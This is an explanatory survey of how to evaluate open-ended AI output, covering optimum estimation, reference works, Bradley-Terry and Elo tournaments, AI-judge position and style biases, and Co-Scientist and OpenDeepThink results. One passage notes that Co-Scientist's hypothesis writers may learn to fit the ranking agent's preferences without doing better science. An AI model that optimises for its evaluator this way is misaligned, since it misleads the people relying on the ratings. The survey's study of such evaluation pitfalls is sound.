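Say that 27 runs have an average cost of 120 and a best cost of 110. With a shape parameter of k = 3, the estimated optimum is 105, which is 5 units below the best run. With k = 6, it is about 96, or 14 units below. Both distributions have a single, roughly symmetrical hump, so they would be hard to tell apart from 27 results.

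More runs would reduce this uncertainty, but they would not correct the error that arises when every run misses the same kind of solution. The runs then give an estimate of the best that search can reach, which may be far from the true optimum. GPT-5's attempts at the block-packing task show how this could happen. The model usually stored the packing as a list of moves, which made free space hard to find, and its valid programs scored between 20 and 70. When Mang and colleagues told it to keep the packing in a two-dimensional grid, nearly 80% of its attempts scored between 80 and 85. Someone fitting an endpoint to the original attempts could easily have placed the limit near 70.

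Search programs also violate the theorem's assumptions in smaller ways. Each step of a search usually depends on the one before, so a run's result is not the best of independent draws. Many problems have only whole-number objective values, so several runs may end at exactly the same value, which a smooth curve describes poorly. The estimate from repeated runs may be closer to the optimum than the proven limit from a relaxation, which may be loose, but the estimate can lie on either side of the optimum.

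### Published work as the reference

None of these methods works on open-ended tasks, but an evaluator can still compare the work with something experts have already accepted. OpenAI's GDPval, for example, compares AI output with professionals' deliverables.

*AInstein* (Mishra, Sahu and colleagues, 2025) used machine-learning papers as reference works. The researchers took 1,214 papers accepted at a major conference, ICLR 2025, and had an AI model restate the problem in each abstract without revealing the solution. Another model then proposed a solution and revised it in response to criticism. In a small tournament, the researchers compared solutions in pairs, entering the original human abstracts alongside solutions from four AI configurations.

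The human abstracts won 17 of their 18 decided comparisons and had the highest Elo rating, 1187, which is computed from wins and losses. The best AI configuration, which used OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B both to propose solutions and to criticise them, scored 1119, and the other three scored between 828 and 939. The researchers judged the comparisons themselves, with the AI solutions anonymised and their order shuffled. They may have preferred the abstracts partly because these described completed research and read like finished work, while the AI solutions were only proposals.

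The abstracts are a reference point of familiar quality for comparing other work. In the tournament, these judges preferred accepted papers to the AI solutions. The abstracts don't bound how good a solution could be, because reviewers accept papers they find good enough, and an accepted paper need not contain the best solution to its problem. There may be far better solutions that neither the humans nor the models thought of.

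Evaluators who reward similarity to an anchor can also penalise a better approach. Mishra and colleagues had GPT-OSS-120B judge whether each solution would work in theory and, separately, whether it matched the published one. In one set of results under the strict criteria, the judge found that the best configuration succeeded on 74% of problems but matched the published solution on only 19%. An evaluator who used the published solution as an answer key would have rejected most of the solutions the judge considered sound.

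It is hard to say how many of those solutions were good alternatives. GPT-OSS-120B classed 59% of them as valid and new, but it was judging its own work. When Alibaba's Qwen3-235B judged them instead, it found more of them successful (84%) but classed only 15% as valid and new. The two judges agreed closely on how often the solutions matched the paper but disagreed about those that departed from it, where the paper is least useful for judging.

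An example from Mishra and colleagues shows how a published solution can shape the verdict. The task was to make a type of neural network better at recognising when it might be wrong, while keeping it light enough for small devices. The published solution used an idea from neuroscience, while two AI models proposed established statistical methods. Mishra and colleagues judged both AI solutions technically sound but faulted them for missing the published paper's creative leap. That is a reasonable judgment of originality, but it doesn't establish which method would work best, and a user with a small device might prefer a conventional one.

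A reference also becomes less informative as candidates improve. Distinguishing a system that beats it 50% of the time from one that beats it 60% of the time takes roughly 400 comparisons per system, assuming the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the systems beat it 97% and 98% of the time, it takes almost 4,000 per system, even though the better system's odds of winning are about 1.5 times the other's in both cases. Once most candidates beat the reference, it is better to compare them with each other or find a stronger reference.

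A stronger reference is easy to recognize when the score can be computed, because anyone can verify that a tour of length 105 is shorter than one of length 110. With research or writing, someone has to judge that the new work is better than the old. If the evaluator whose accuracy is in question makes that judgment, its mistakes become part of the standard for later work.

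## How a tournament turns pairwise judgments into a ranking

In a tournament, the organiser gathers several candidates, asks evaluators to compare them two at a time, and computes a score for each from the judgments. This does not need a reference work, because the candidates are compared with each other. Exam researchers have ranked school essays this way, and AI researchers use it to rank language models. The organiser has to decide which candidates to enter, which pairs to compare, how to collect the judgments, how to turn them into scores, and how to state the uncertainty.

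### The pool and the schedule

The candidates may be essays by different pupils, several drafts of one research plan, or AI models that have answered the same list of requests. A pairing of two models covers their answers to every request on the list.

The schedule with the fewest pairings compares every candidate with one fixed baseline. A round robin compares every candidate with every other, which takes n(n − 1)/2 pairings for n candidates. Random partial pairing uses a sample of those pairings. Swiss pairing, which comes from chess, proceeds in rounds and matches candidates that have done about equally well so far, so evaluators spend little time on lopsided pairs.

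| Schedule | 20 candidates | 150 candidates | 1,000 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed baseline, taken from the pool | 19 | 149 | 999 |
| Swiss, with log₂ n rounds (rounded up) | 50 | 600 | 5,000 |
| Random, ten comparisons per candidate | 100 | 750 | 5,000 |
| Round robin | 190 | 11,175 | 499,500 |

A tournament that skips some pairs must still link every candidate to every other, directly or through a chain of comparisons. If evaluators compare the essays of two school classes only within each class, the results can't show which class wrote better. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports that linking a large pool of n candidates by random pairing requires comparing at least about (log n)/n of all pairs. For 1,000 candidates, this is 0.7% of the pairs, or about seven comparisons per candidate.

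### Collecting the judgments

Evaluators may favour whichever work they see first, and AI judges often do. The usual remedy is to show each pair in both orders and average the results, as Qian, Sun and colleagues do in *Who can we trust?* (2026). If p_AB is the judge's probability for A when A comes first, and p_BA its probability for B when B comes first, the corrected probability for A is

p′_AB = ½ (p_AB + 1 − p_BA)

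Suppose a judge gives A an 80% chance of being better when A comes first, and gives B a 60% chance when B comes first, which leaves A with 40%. The corrected figure for A is the average of 80% and 40%, or 60%.

Asking judges to choose between pieces of work also avoids some problems with marks. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) finds that AI judges inflated academic papers' grades by 2 to 2.8 points with methods that grade each paper on its own, and by at most 0.67 points with comparative methods. At a fixed pass mark, direct rating led to the right accept-or-reject decision for 42.2% of papers and a tournament for 64.2%, while rejecting every paper would have been right for 60.3%. But the two methods were about equally good at placing accepted papers above rejected ones, scoring 0.682 for direct rating and 0.672 for the tournament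 on a measure where chance gives 0.5. The tournament's advantage therefore came from where its grades fell relative to the pass mark, not from ordering the papers better.

### From verdicts to scores

The Bradley-Terry model gives each candidate i a single strength u_i and derives the chance of winning from the difference between two strengths:

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(u_i − u_j)))

To fit the model, a computer finds the strengths that make the observed verdicts most probable. If W_ij is the number of times i beat j, it maximises the log-likelihood

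ℓ(u) = Σ W_ij ln P(i beats j), summed over all ordered pairs i ≠ j

Only differences between strengths matter, so the zero point is arbitrary. Many organisers convert strengths to the Elo scale, familiar from chess:

Elo_i = 1500 + (400 / ln 10) × u_i

On this scale, a win rate of 70% corresponds to a gap of 400 × log₁₀(0.7/0.3), or about 147 points. If A beats B 70% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time, A is rated 294 points above C. The odds multiply to (7/3)² = 49/9, so the model predicts that A beats C about 84% of the time. No evaluator has to compare A with C directly, so a tournament can rank the whole pool without judging every pair.

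The prediction may be wrong, because with 20 candidates the model describes 190 win rates using only 19 free numbers. No set of strengths can reproduce circular verdicts, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The prediction can be wrong even without a circle. Suppose A beats B in 7 of 10 comparisons, B beats C in 7 of 10, and A beats C in 6 of 10. The best-fitting scores place A 72 points above B and B 72 points above C. With those scores, the predicted win rate for A is 60% against B and 70% against C, whereas the evaluators preferred A 70% of the time against B and 60% against C. The fit reproduces each candidate's total number of wins (13, 10 and 7) but not the result of each pairing. In a round robin with equally many comparisons per pair, the model therefore ranks candidates exactly as a count of wins would. The two rankings can differ only when candidates have faced different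 opponents.

A candidate that wins every comparison has no finite score, because raising its score always makes the verdicts more probable. This is common in practice. *Parameter estimation in Comparative Judgement* (2024) describes a study of 150 school essays with random pairing in which eight essays won or lost every comparison. Adding a penalty for extreme scores keeps them finite.

### Fixed baseline or round robin

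Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested how consistent AI judges' verdicts are with one another and how much the schedule of comparisons affects the ranking. They used AlpacaEval, a test that ranks AI models by how often a judge prefers their answers to those of a fixed baseline, OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo. They compared 20 models, with GPT-4-Turbo and the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo as judges. They showed each judge every pair of answers twice in each order and averaged the resulting probabilities.

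They measured intransitivity within groups of three models in two ways. The first is the share of requests on which the three verdicts conflict, counting an average probability between 0.475 and 0.525 as a tie. Conflicts include full circles and milder cases, such as A beating B and B beating C while A only ties with C. The second uses the Bradley-Terry formula to predict each pair's win probability from the other two pairs, then averages the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the predicted and observed probabilities, which is zero when they agree.

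| Gaps between neighbours in the group of three | GPT-4-Turbo: conflicts | GPT-4-Turbo: distance | GPT-3.5-Turbo: conflicts | GPT-3.5-Turbo: distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both large | 3.98% | 0.11 | 21.37% | 0.27 |
| Large at the top, small at the bottom | 5.96% | 0.13 | 22.48% | 0.26 |
| Small at the top, large at the bottom | 3.98% | 0.12 | 22.86% | 0.26 |
| Both small | 8.45% | 0.14 | 20.87% | 0.26 |

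GPT-4-Turbo contradicted itself most often when the three models were close in quality. Most of its conflicts involved near-ties, and removing the tie band cut its conflict rate to between 0.25% and 2.86%. GPT-3.5-Turbo did about equally badly whether or not the models were close. On more than 96% of requests, at least one of its three verdicts changed when the answers swapped places, so it was responding mainly to position.

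Position also explains most of GPT-4-Turbo's conflicts. In the group with two small gaps, 67 of the 68 conflicts occurred on requests where swapping the answers had changed a verdict. Only one occurred among the 217 requests where no verdict changed. Xu and colleagues argue from conflicts of this second kind that the judge's own criteria also contribute. Asking the judge to reason before choosing made its verdicts change less often when the answers were swapped, but raised the number of conflicts from 68 to 153.

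These conflicts largely cancelled out when averaged over all the requests, and no three models formed a circle in their overall win rates. The sizes of the win rates were still slightly inconsistent. GPT-4-Turbo tied with GPT-4o, which beat Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time, so GPT-4-Turbo should also have beaten Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time, but it won 72%.

Small misfits like this can change a ranking that depends on one baseline. Xu and colleagues computed 20 rankings, each with a different model as the baseline. Only 20% of the models held the same position in all 20 rankings, and on average 61% held the same position in any two. This measure is strict because two nearly equal neighbours that trade places both count as having moved. It also doesn't show how far the models moved.

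Xu and colleagues tested whether a round robin did better than a fixed baseline by comparing both rankings with that of Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote between models' answers. The round robin ranking ordered 160 of the 190 pairs of models the same way as the public ranking, compared with 155 for the fixed baseline. Kendall's correlation, which is the share of pairs that two rankings order the same way minus the share they order differently, was 0.684 for the round robin and 0.632 for the fixed baseline. Correcting for the judge's preference for longer answers made a much bigger difference, raising the number of matching pairs to 177 for the round robin and 173 for the fixed baseline.

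Swiss-Wise Iterative Matchmaking needs fewer pairings than a full round robin. It adds models to the ranking one at a time, first comparing each new model with a randomly chosen model from those already ranked. It then refits the scores and compares the new model with the one whose score is closest, among those not yet compared with it. It repeats this step until the new model has had about log₂ M opponents, where M is the number of models already ranked. Adding a model to a ranking of 20 takes five pairings instead of 20, and ranking 20 models from scratch takes 65 instead of 190. In tests without the length correction, the rankings agreed with human votes almost exactly as well as those from a full round robin.

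### How cost grows as candidates get closer

Evaluators must compare close candidates many times to establish which is better, so a tournament needs more verdicts than pairings. The table gives the number of independent verdicts needed to show that one candidate beats another more than half the time, again at the 5% significance level with an 80% chance of detection.

| True win rate of the better candidate | Elo gap | Verdicts needed |
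|---|---|---|
| 70% | 147 | about 47 |
| 60% | 70 | about 190 |
| 55% | 35 | about 780 |
| 51% | 7 | about 19,600 |

Halving a small gap in quality between two entries roughly quadruples the number of verdicts needed to tell them apart. If the organiser doubles the pool while the range of quality stays the same, neighbours in the ranking are half as far apart and there are twice as many of them, so separating every neighbouring pair takes about eight times as many verdicts. An organiser who only wants to tell the top tenth from the bottom tenth needs far fewer.

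### Evidence from school essays

Education researchers call the method comparative judgement and have used it for decades. *Comparative judgement as a research tool* (Kinnear, Jones and Davies, 2025) reanalysed 101 datasets from several disciplines and concluded that ten comparisons per script are generally enough. Each comparison involves two scripts, so 150 essays need about 750 judgments. Earlier recommendations were often higher. A review of 49 assessments suggested 10 to 14 comparisons per script for a reliability of 0.70 and 26 to 37 for 0.90, and a simulation study recommended at least 41 for an accurate estimate of the reliability itself.

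The reliability in these recommendations is usually the scale separation reliability, the estimated share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between scripts:

SSR = (SD² − MSE) / SD²

SD is the standard deviation of the fitted scores, and MSE is the average of their squared standard errors. A more direct check is to split the judges into two random groups, fit the model to each group's verdicts and correlate the two sets of scores. This tends to underestimate reliability because each set of scores uses only half the data. Kinnear and colleagues found that SSR is a reasonable substitute for agreement between judges, but they recommend a threshold of 0.8 instead of the usual 0.7.

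Even a reliability of 0.8 leaves individual positions very uncertain. The typical standard error is then about 0.45 standard deviations, so a 95% interval extends almost 0.9 standard deviations either side of a score. If the scores follow a bell curve, the interval for an essay in the middle of a pool of 150 runs from roughly 29th place to 122nd. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) argues for measures tied more closely to the uncertainty in the ranks. Such measures would suit an organiser who has to pick a winner or a shortlist.

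### How adaptive pairing inflates reliability

Some organisers use earlier verdicts to choose each new pair, matching scripts with similar scores. The reliabilities reported for this adaptive pairing can be very high. Whitehouse and Pollitt (2012), in *Using adaptive comparative judgement to obtain a highly reliable rank order*, obtained 0.97 for 564 geography essays with 23 judges. Bramley and Wheadon (2015), in *The reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgement*, showed by simulation that adaptive pairing can raise the reliability statistic substantially, and that values above 0.8 can arise even from random verdicts.

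If judges decide every comparison by tossing a coin, some scripts win their early comparisons by luck, and the adaptive schedule then matches these winners with one another. Few later comparisons are between early winners and early losers, so there is little evidence to correct the accidental gap between them. The fitted scores spread out, SD² grows, and SSR rises even though the scripts don't differ. Fang and colleagues note that the standard analysis implicitly assumes that the choice of pairs doesn't depend on the candidates' strengths, but adaptive pairing chooses pairs using estimates of those strengths.

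Bramley and Vitello compared adaptive and random pairing on 150 diary entries or blog posts of about 500 words, which pupils had written for a national English exam. *Is comparative judgement just a quick form of multiple marking?* (2018) describes these essays. Adaptive pairing gave a reliability of 0.97 and random pairing 0.72. The researchers used a round robin of 20 of the essays to estimate how far the adaptive scores had spread, and correcting for this lowered 0.97 to 0.84. That is still above 0.72, but the scores from random pairing correlated slightly better with outside measures, so the higher reliability did not bring greater validity.

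Part of the inflation may come from the fitting method. *Parameter estimation in Comparative Judgement* reanalysed the same verdicts, and its results strongly suggest that the original estimates were biased, especially under adaptive pairing, because the method lacked an adequate penalty on extreme scores. The developers of the adaptive software also revised their algorithm, according to *Examining the reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgement*.

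*On the bias and stability of the results of comparative judgment* lists two causes of overestimation besides adaptive pairing: judges who apply different underlying standards, and scripts that differ little in true quality. Both are likely in open-ended work. Xu and colleagues also use adaptive pairing, but a lucky early result is less of a danger there because each pairing averages verdicts over many requests.

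### Graded verdicts and unequal judges

An ordinary Bradley-Terry fit records only who won, so a narrow win counts as much as a decisive one. Kargi and Salinas (2026), in *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings*, had eight AI judges score answers from 55 models on six criteria. They converted the average difference in score, s, into a probability:

y = 1 / (1 + e^(−βs))

They chose β so that the probabilities matched human votes on other models, and used the probability y in the likelihood in place of a win or a loss. With β = 0.5, a one-point lead means a 62% chance of being better, and a six-point lead means a 95% chance.

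Replacing plain wins and losses with graded verdicts made the distances between models more accurate but barely changed their order. With plain wins and losses, Elo ratings based on the judges' verdicts differed from those based on human votes by 45.9 points on average, because the judges exaggerated the gaps between strong and weak models. Graded verdicts reduced the average difference to 17.9 points. In the round robin of Xu and colleagues, the ranking from graded verdicts agreed with human voters on two more pairs of models, out of 190, than the ranking from wins and losses.

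Graded verdicts help only if the grades are informative. Qian and colleagues compared AI judges' rankings of news summaries with human scores. For six of eight small judges, rankings based on plain wins and losses correlated better overall with the human scores than rankings based on graded verdicts, because the judges' probabilities were often inconsistent. Pooling all eight judges partly cancelled out the inconsistencies, and graded verdicts then did better.

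They also let the model estimate how much to trust each judge. Judge k gets its own parameter σ_k, which shrinks or stretches the differences in strength as that judge perceives them:

P_k(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(u_i − u_j)/σ_k))

A judge whose probabilities barely follow the common ranking gets a large σ_k and has less influence. The computer estimates the strengths and the σ_k values together, without human labels. On the news summaries, this weighting raised the correlation with human scores from 0.494 to 0.505. The best single judge, Google's Gemma-2-9B, reached 0.504 alone, so the main benefit was not having to know in advance which judge was best. Because the method rewards consistency rather than accuracy, the weighted ranking may favor longer summaries if most of the judges consistently do.

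### Reporting the uncertainty

Most organisers estimate uncertainty by resampling the comparisons and refitting the model many times. The resulting interval shows how much the scores would vary with other comparisons by the same judge, but it leaves out the choice of judge, which can matter far more. Kargi and Salinas point to Arena-Hard, another test with a fixed baseline, where Google's Gemini-2.5 won 79.0% of comparisons with one judge and 49.1% with another, dropping from second place to eighth. The stated margins of error were only 2 and 2.5 percentage points.

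Kargi and Salinas widen the intervals to allow for this kind of disagreement between AI judges and people. They take models with both AI-derived and human-derived ratings and divide each model's error by its resampling error. They then find the multiplier that would have made the intervals cover about 90% of these models, and apply it to a new model's resampling error. The typical interval was 132 to 261 Elo points wide, depending on the judge, when verdicts were plain wins and losses. Graded verdicts narrowed it to 74 to 143 points, and it still covered at least 92% of the test models on average. The narrowest intervals extend 37 points either side of the estimate, and a 37-point difference corresponds to a win rate of about 55%.

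The 90% guarantee holds on average over new models that resemble those used to set the multiplier, and it can fail for a new type of model or a different mix of requests. It also requires human ratings for a few dozen comparable candidates. A leaderboard of AI models has these, but someone ranking six drafts of a research plan usually does not.

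## What a tournament ranking does and does not establish

A candidate can rank first with a narrow interval around its score and still be poor work, because its rank depends on which candidates entered and on what the evaluator notices.

### The best of the pool

If the quality of a generator's candidates follows a normal distribution, the best of n candidates has an expected quality of

E[best of n] = mean + d_n × SD

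where d_n is about 1.5 for 10 candidates, 2.5 for 100 and 3.2 for 1,000. Going from 10 candidates to 100 adds about one standard deviation. The next tenfold increase adds only 0.7.

These figures assume an evaluator who always finds the best candidate. If tournament scores correlate with true quality at r, and both are normally distributed, the winner's expected quality is r × d_n standard deviations above the mean. With r = 0.4, the winner among 1,000 candidates averages 1.3 standard deviations above the mean, which is less than a perfect evaluator would get from ten candidates.

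A large pool may also contain few distinct candidates. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) had Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 4,000 research ideas on each of seven topics. After they removed near-duplicates, about 5% were left, or roughly 200 per topic. The best of 200 independent draws from a normal distribution is expected to lie 2.7 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 3.6 for the best of 4,000.

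Generating more attempts doesn't help if the generator never tries the best approach. GPT-5's block packings, for example, improved sharply only when Mang and colleagues told it to store the packing as a grid. A tournament among the original attempts could have had a clear winner without showing that much better packings were possible.

### What a rating gap measures

Suppose an evaluator perceives the quality q of each candidate with random error of scale σ. In the Bradley-Terry model, the fitted difference in strength is then

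u_i − u_j = (q_i − q_j) / σ

If the evaluator becomes twice as consistent, every Elo gap doubles, although the work hasn't changed. The evaluator's error may also be small for some kinds of difference and large for others. Suppose two research plans are identical except for a spelling mistake in one title, and the evaluator prefers the clean copy 99% of the time, which gives a gap of about 800 Elo points. Two other plans differ in the importance of their research questions, but the evaluator prefers the plan with the more important question only 60% of the time. That gives a gap of about 70 points, one eleventh of the gap produced by the spelling mistake.

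A rating has a clearer meaning when it comes from an outside test. *OpenDeepThink*, a system that writes, compares and revises computer programs, reports a gain of 405 points on the rating scale of the programming site Codeforces. This rating depends on whether programs pass the site's tests on problems of known difficulty, not on which programs a model prefers. For a problem rated 3,100, the gain would raise the chance of a correct solution from 19% to 71%. The exact size of the gain is uncertain because the ratings come from only 73 problems.

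### Errors that every comparison shares

More comparisons usually make a ranking more accurate. *From Replication to Redesign* (2025) found that rankings of academic papers improved as more AI agents compared the papers, and that comparing fewer than 2% of all possible pairs was enough for a good ranking. But repeating comparisons removes only errors that vary from one comparison to the next.

If an evaluator favours polished writing so strongly that it prefers the worse of two plans 62% of the time, the majority of 101 independent verdicts will be wrong about 99% of the time. The organiser would then report a narrow interval around the wrong answer.

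Stephan, Zhu and colleagues (*From Calculation to Adjudication*, 2024) found a bias of this kind in AI judges of mathematics. The judges read pairs of worked answers to questions with known solutions. When only one answer was right, their accuracy depended heavily on which model wrote the right answer. If it was the generally weaker model, their accuracy was often below 20%. Simple classifiers that used only word choice or grammatical patterns predicted about 70 to 75% of the judges' decisions, though a judge that often gives the same verdict is easier to predict.

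This bias did little harm when the aim was to rank models. The large judges consistently chose more answers from the better model, partly because they favoured its answers even when those answers were wrong. The judges were much less successful at choosing individual answers. On average, their choices were at most 0.9 percentage points more accurate than the better model's answers alone. A tournament that ranks models well may therefore still be a poor way to pick one piece of work.

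Style can also affect judgments of research. Huang and Zhou's *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* cites an experiment by Baumann and colleagues on 60 randomly chosen papers. An automated rewrite that mostly changed style and added no new experiments raised the scores AI reviewers gave them.

### When the evaluator also made the ranking

If an AI model ranks forty research plans and an experimenter then tests the same model on pairs from that ranking, it will almost certainly do well, but this shows only that the model is consistent with itself. A model that always prefers the longer plan would also score close to 100%.

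To avoid this, the experimenter needs a ranking to which the evaluator under test contributed no verdicts. The evaluator also shouldn't see the ranking or the critiques behind it. Its mistakes must be unrelated to the ranking's mistakes as well, which is harder to arrange. If the evaluator orders a share a of pairs correctly, the ranking orders a share r correctly, and their errors are independent, they agree on

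a × r + (1 − a) × (1 − r)

of pairs. For an evaluator that is right 70% of the time and a ranking that is right 80% of the time, this is 62%. If the evaluator instead makes all of the ranking's mistakes, plus some of its own, they agree on 90%. The evaluator is equally accurate in both cases, so agreement alone can't reveal its accuracy.

Using models from different companies as judges doesn't guarantee independent judgments, because the models may have learned from similar text and may all tend to rate long answers higher. In the tests by Stephan and colleagues, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and two of Alibaba's Qwen models had very similar accuracy on each pairing of candidate models. They may have made many of the same mistakes, although similar accuracy doesn't prove it.

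The generator can also adapt to the evaluator. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google system in which several AI agents write, criticise and revise research hypotheses. One agent ranks the hypotheses in an Elo tournament. Across 203 research goals, hypotheses produced later in a run had higher ratings. On a harder set of 15 goals, the ratings showed no sign of levelling off.

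These ratings don't show how much of the improvement was real. Another agent summarises the tournament's debates and adds the lessons to the instructions of the agents that write hypotheses, so the later hypotheses may be better science, or they may fit the ranking agent's preferences more closely. A steady rise in Elo also doesn't show that there is room for improvement, because Elo measures success against the other entrants. Gottweis and colleagues point out that the ratings are not based on independent ground truth.

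### Co-Scientist on questions with known answers

Gottweis and colleagues tested Co-Scientist's Elo ratings on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. They gave Co-Scientist each question as a research goal, let it produce and rate its answers, and checked every answer against the key. They then calculated the share of correct answers in each 50-point Elo band.

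Answers with higher ratings were more often correct on average, but this could be only because easy questions supplied more of the highly rated answers. To provide a comparison, Gemini 2.0, the model underlying Co-Scientist, answered each question 32 times, which gave a reference accuracy for the mix of questions in each rating band. Higher-ranked answers were also more accurate on average in a separate analysis by rank within each question.

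The top-rated answer was correct on 78.4% of questions. Gottweis and colleagues don't compare this with the accuracy of a randomly chosen Co-Scientist answer or of the most common answer, so we can't tell how much the tournament added. On the 134 questions where a revised answer finished first, the best revised answer was correct 75.4% of the time and the best unrevised one 70.9%. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −2 to 11 percentage points, so revision may not have helped.

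The evidence from actual research goals is weaker. Experts ranked the output of Co-Scientist and three other AI systems on 11 goals without knowing which system had produced it. Co-Scientist had the best average rank, 2.36, but four equally good systems would each average 2.5. With 11 goals, a difference of 0.14 could easily be due to chance.

Co-Scientist also proposed drugs that slowed the growth of leukaemia cells in the laboratory. Experts chose these drugs from its top-ranked suggestions, so the results can't show whether high-ranked suggestions do better than low-ranked ones. That would require testing some low-ranked suggestions too.

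### OpenDeepThink and programs that pass or fail

*OpenDeepThink* provides a clearer baseline. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro writes 20 programs for a contest problem and compares each with four others. The system discards the bottom quarter, keeps the top quarter, and has the model revise the top three quarters using the criticisms from the comparisons. After three rounds, the system chooses which program to submit through a final tournament with ten comparisons per program. The model never has access to the tests that determine whether a program is correct.

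| | All 192 problems | 64 hardest problems |
|---|---|---|
| A random program from the first 20 is correct | 61% | 11% |
| The top-ranked program of the first 20 is correct | 72% | 23% |
| At least one of the first 20 is correct | 83% | 50% |
| The final choice after revision is correct | 83% | 50% |

A perfect evaluator choosing from the first 20 programs would have raised accuracy by 22 percentage points, from 61% to 83%. The tournament gained half of that. On the hardest problems, it gained 12 of a possible 39 points. The final choice did better because revision had added new programs to the pool.

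Revision rarely helped when the initial pool contained no correct program. In tests with two other Gemini models, seventeen problems had no correct program among the first 20, and the share of correct programs for each of these problems never exceeded 5% in later rounds.

Comparing programs in pairs also seems to have worked better than judging them one at a time. In a baseline with a similar budget, the model revised and then judged each program separately. The final choice was correct on 41% of the hardest problems, against 50% for *OpenDeepThink*, a difference of only about six problems. Most of that difference probably came from selection, because the two pools were almost equally good, with 33% and 36% of programs correct.

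The method did less well on 82 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult test covering many subjects. After two rounds of revision, the top-ranked answer's accuracy fell from 58.5% to 54.3%, while the most common answer's accuracy rose by 3.1 points. On the eight questions in the humanities and social sciences, the top-ranked answer's accuracy fell from 75% to 50%. The sample is small, but we would expect such a drop if the judge repeatedly favoured the wrong kind of answer.

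### Why one right answer makes judging easier

Both tests count every candidate as right or wrong, so neither includes solutions that are valid but worse than others. On these tests, a judge can solve the problem itself and check which candidate agrees with its solution. A judge can also write its own research plan, but a proposal that differs from that plan may be better.

Correct answers also tend to match, while mistakes can vary, so a judge could do well by favouring the most common answer. Stephan and colleagues found that a majority vote was on average at least as accurate as the judge's choices. Among research proposals, however, the most common idea may just be the most obvious one.

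Co-Scientist's tests suggest that the change of task matters. One of its agents reviews hypotheses and scores them for correctness. On GPQA, these scores placed a correct answer above an incorrect one about 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. On a second test, Co-Scientist had to rediscover hypotheses from 200 recent biology papers without access to the papers, and the figure was 52%. Adding lessons from earlier reviews raised it to 60%. The agent scored each hypothesis separately, so the tournament may do better. The second test also rewards agreement with the published hypothesis, so a good alternative could count as a mistake.

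### Rankings of papers and ideas

Conference submissions are closer to open-ended work, and reviewers' scores and decisions give a standard from outside the tournament. To find a judge for their generated ideas, Si and colleagues rewrote 1,200 submissions to the 2024 ICLR conference as project proposals. They randomly paired accepted papers with rejected ones and asked AI models which paper in each pair had been accepted. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was right 71.4% of the time, Claude 3 Opus 63.5% and GPT-4o 61.1%.

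Si and colleagues ran a Swiss tournament with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the judge, then compared the reviewers' average scores for the ten papers it ranked highest and the ten it ranked lowest. The difference was 0.56 points after one round, 1.73 after five and 1.30 after six. They chose five rounds because that gave the best result on these papers, so the 1.73 is probably somewhat inflated.

Five rounds can't identify the ten best papers out of 1,200. Each round halves the number of unbeaten papers, which leaves about 37 with five wins. The top ten therefore came from a group with equal scores. The result shows that the judge could separate papers near the top of the ranking from papers near the bottom, but not that it could order the best papers.

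Huang and Zhou tested the whole ordering, with OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini judging papers from their titles and abstracts. On 232 papers from ICLR 2025, the ranking from an Elo tournament had a rank correlation of 0.410 with reviewers' scores, compared with 0.422 for individual ratings of each paper. They chose these papers from across the range of scores, which makes ordering easier. On all 11,513 scored submissions, the correlation for individual ratings was only 0.204.

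Each method's pass mark was set so that it rejected 59.5% of papers, the true rejection rate. On a scale of agreement with reviewers where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, direct rating scored 0.112, the Elo tournament 0.079 and a Swiss tournament 0.078. Direct rating also needed about a quarter as many calls to the model as Elo. No method was right more often than a rule that rejected every paper.

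Part of the shortfall comes from disagreement among the reviewers. Huang and Zhou estimate that, because of this disagreement, even a perfect judge of what reviewers measure would reach a correlation of only 0.815 with their average scores. But a single human reviewer's scores had a correlation of 0.445 with the average of the others, more than twice the figure for direct rating. GPT-4o-mini dates from 2024 and was given only abstracts, so a stronger model with the full papers might do better.

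Rankings of new ideas are harder to check because nobody has accepted or rejected the ideas. *Chain of Ideas* (2024) ran a round robin between methods of generating ideas, with an AI judge, and had ten researchers compare ideas using the same criteria. Si and colleagues had one of their own team choose the best ideas from the pool that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had ranked. Only 17 of the 49 choices matched the model's, though random selection would have matched about two. This comparison can't show whose choices were better, because someone would have to carry out the ideas to find out.

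Some uses need only a rough ranking. *Allocate Marginal Reviews to Borderline Papers Using LLM Comparative Ranking* (2026) proposes using an AI tournament to find submissions near the acceptance threshold so that they can get extra human reviews. The tournament only has to separate likely borderline papers from clearly strong or weak ones, and people still make the decisions. An organiser could check the ranking by also getting extra reviews for a few randomly chosen papers outside the borderline group.

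## Reasons to doubt that open-ended work has a single quality ordering

A single quality ordering ranks every candidate from worst to best, with ties allowed. A tournament produces a ranking even if the candidates have no such ordering. Delivery routes have a single ordering because they can be ranked by length. Open-ended work may not have one, because of the nature of value, conflicts between criteria, and disagreements among readers.

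### A small improvement that settles nothing

Suppose a funding committee compares two research plans. Plan A would develop a bold new theory of memory, and plan B would run a careful trial of an existing treatment. After long discussion, the committee concludes that neither plan is better. The applicant then adds a week of pilot testing to plan A, producing a slightly better version, A+.

Judges may rank neither a poet nor a novelist above the other. If the two were exactly equal, a slightly better poet would have to rank above the novelist, just as shortening one of two equal routes by a metre makes it shorter than the other. But the judges may still not rank the better poet above the novelist. In that case the first poet and the novelist were not equal, and since neither was better, none of the three usual relations (better, worse or equal) holds between them. The Stanford Encyclopedia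 of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* calls this the small-improvement argument and credits the literary example to Derek Parfit.

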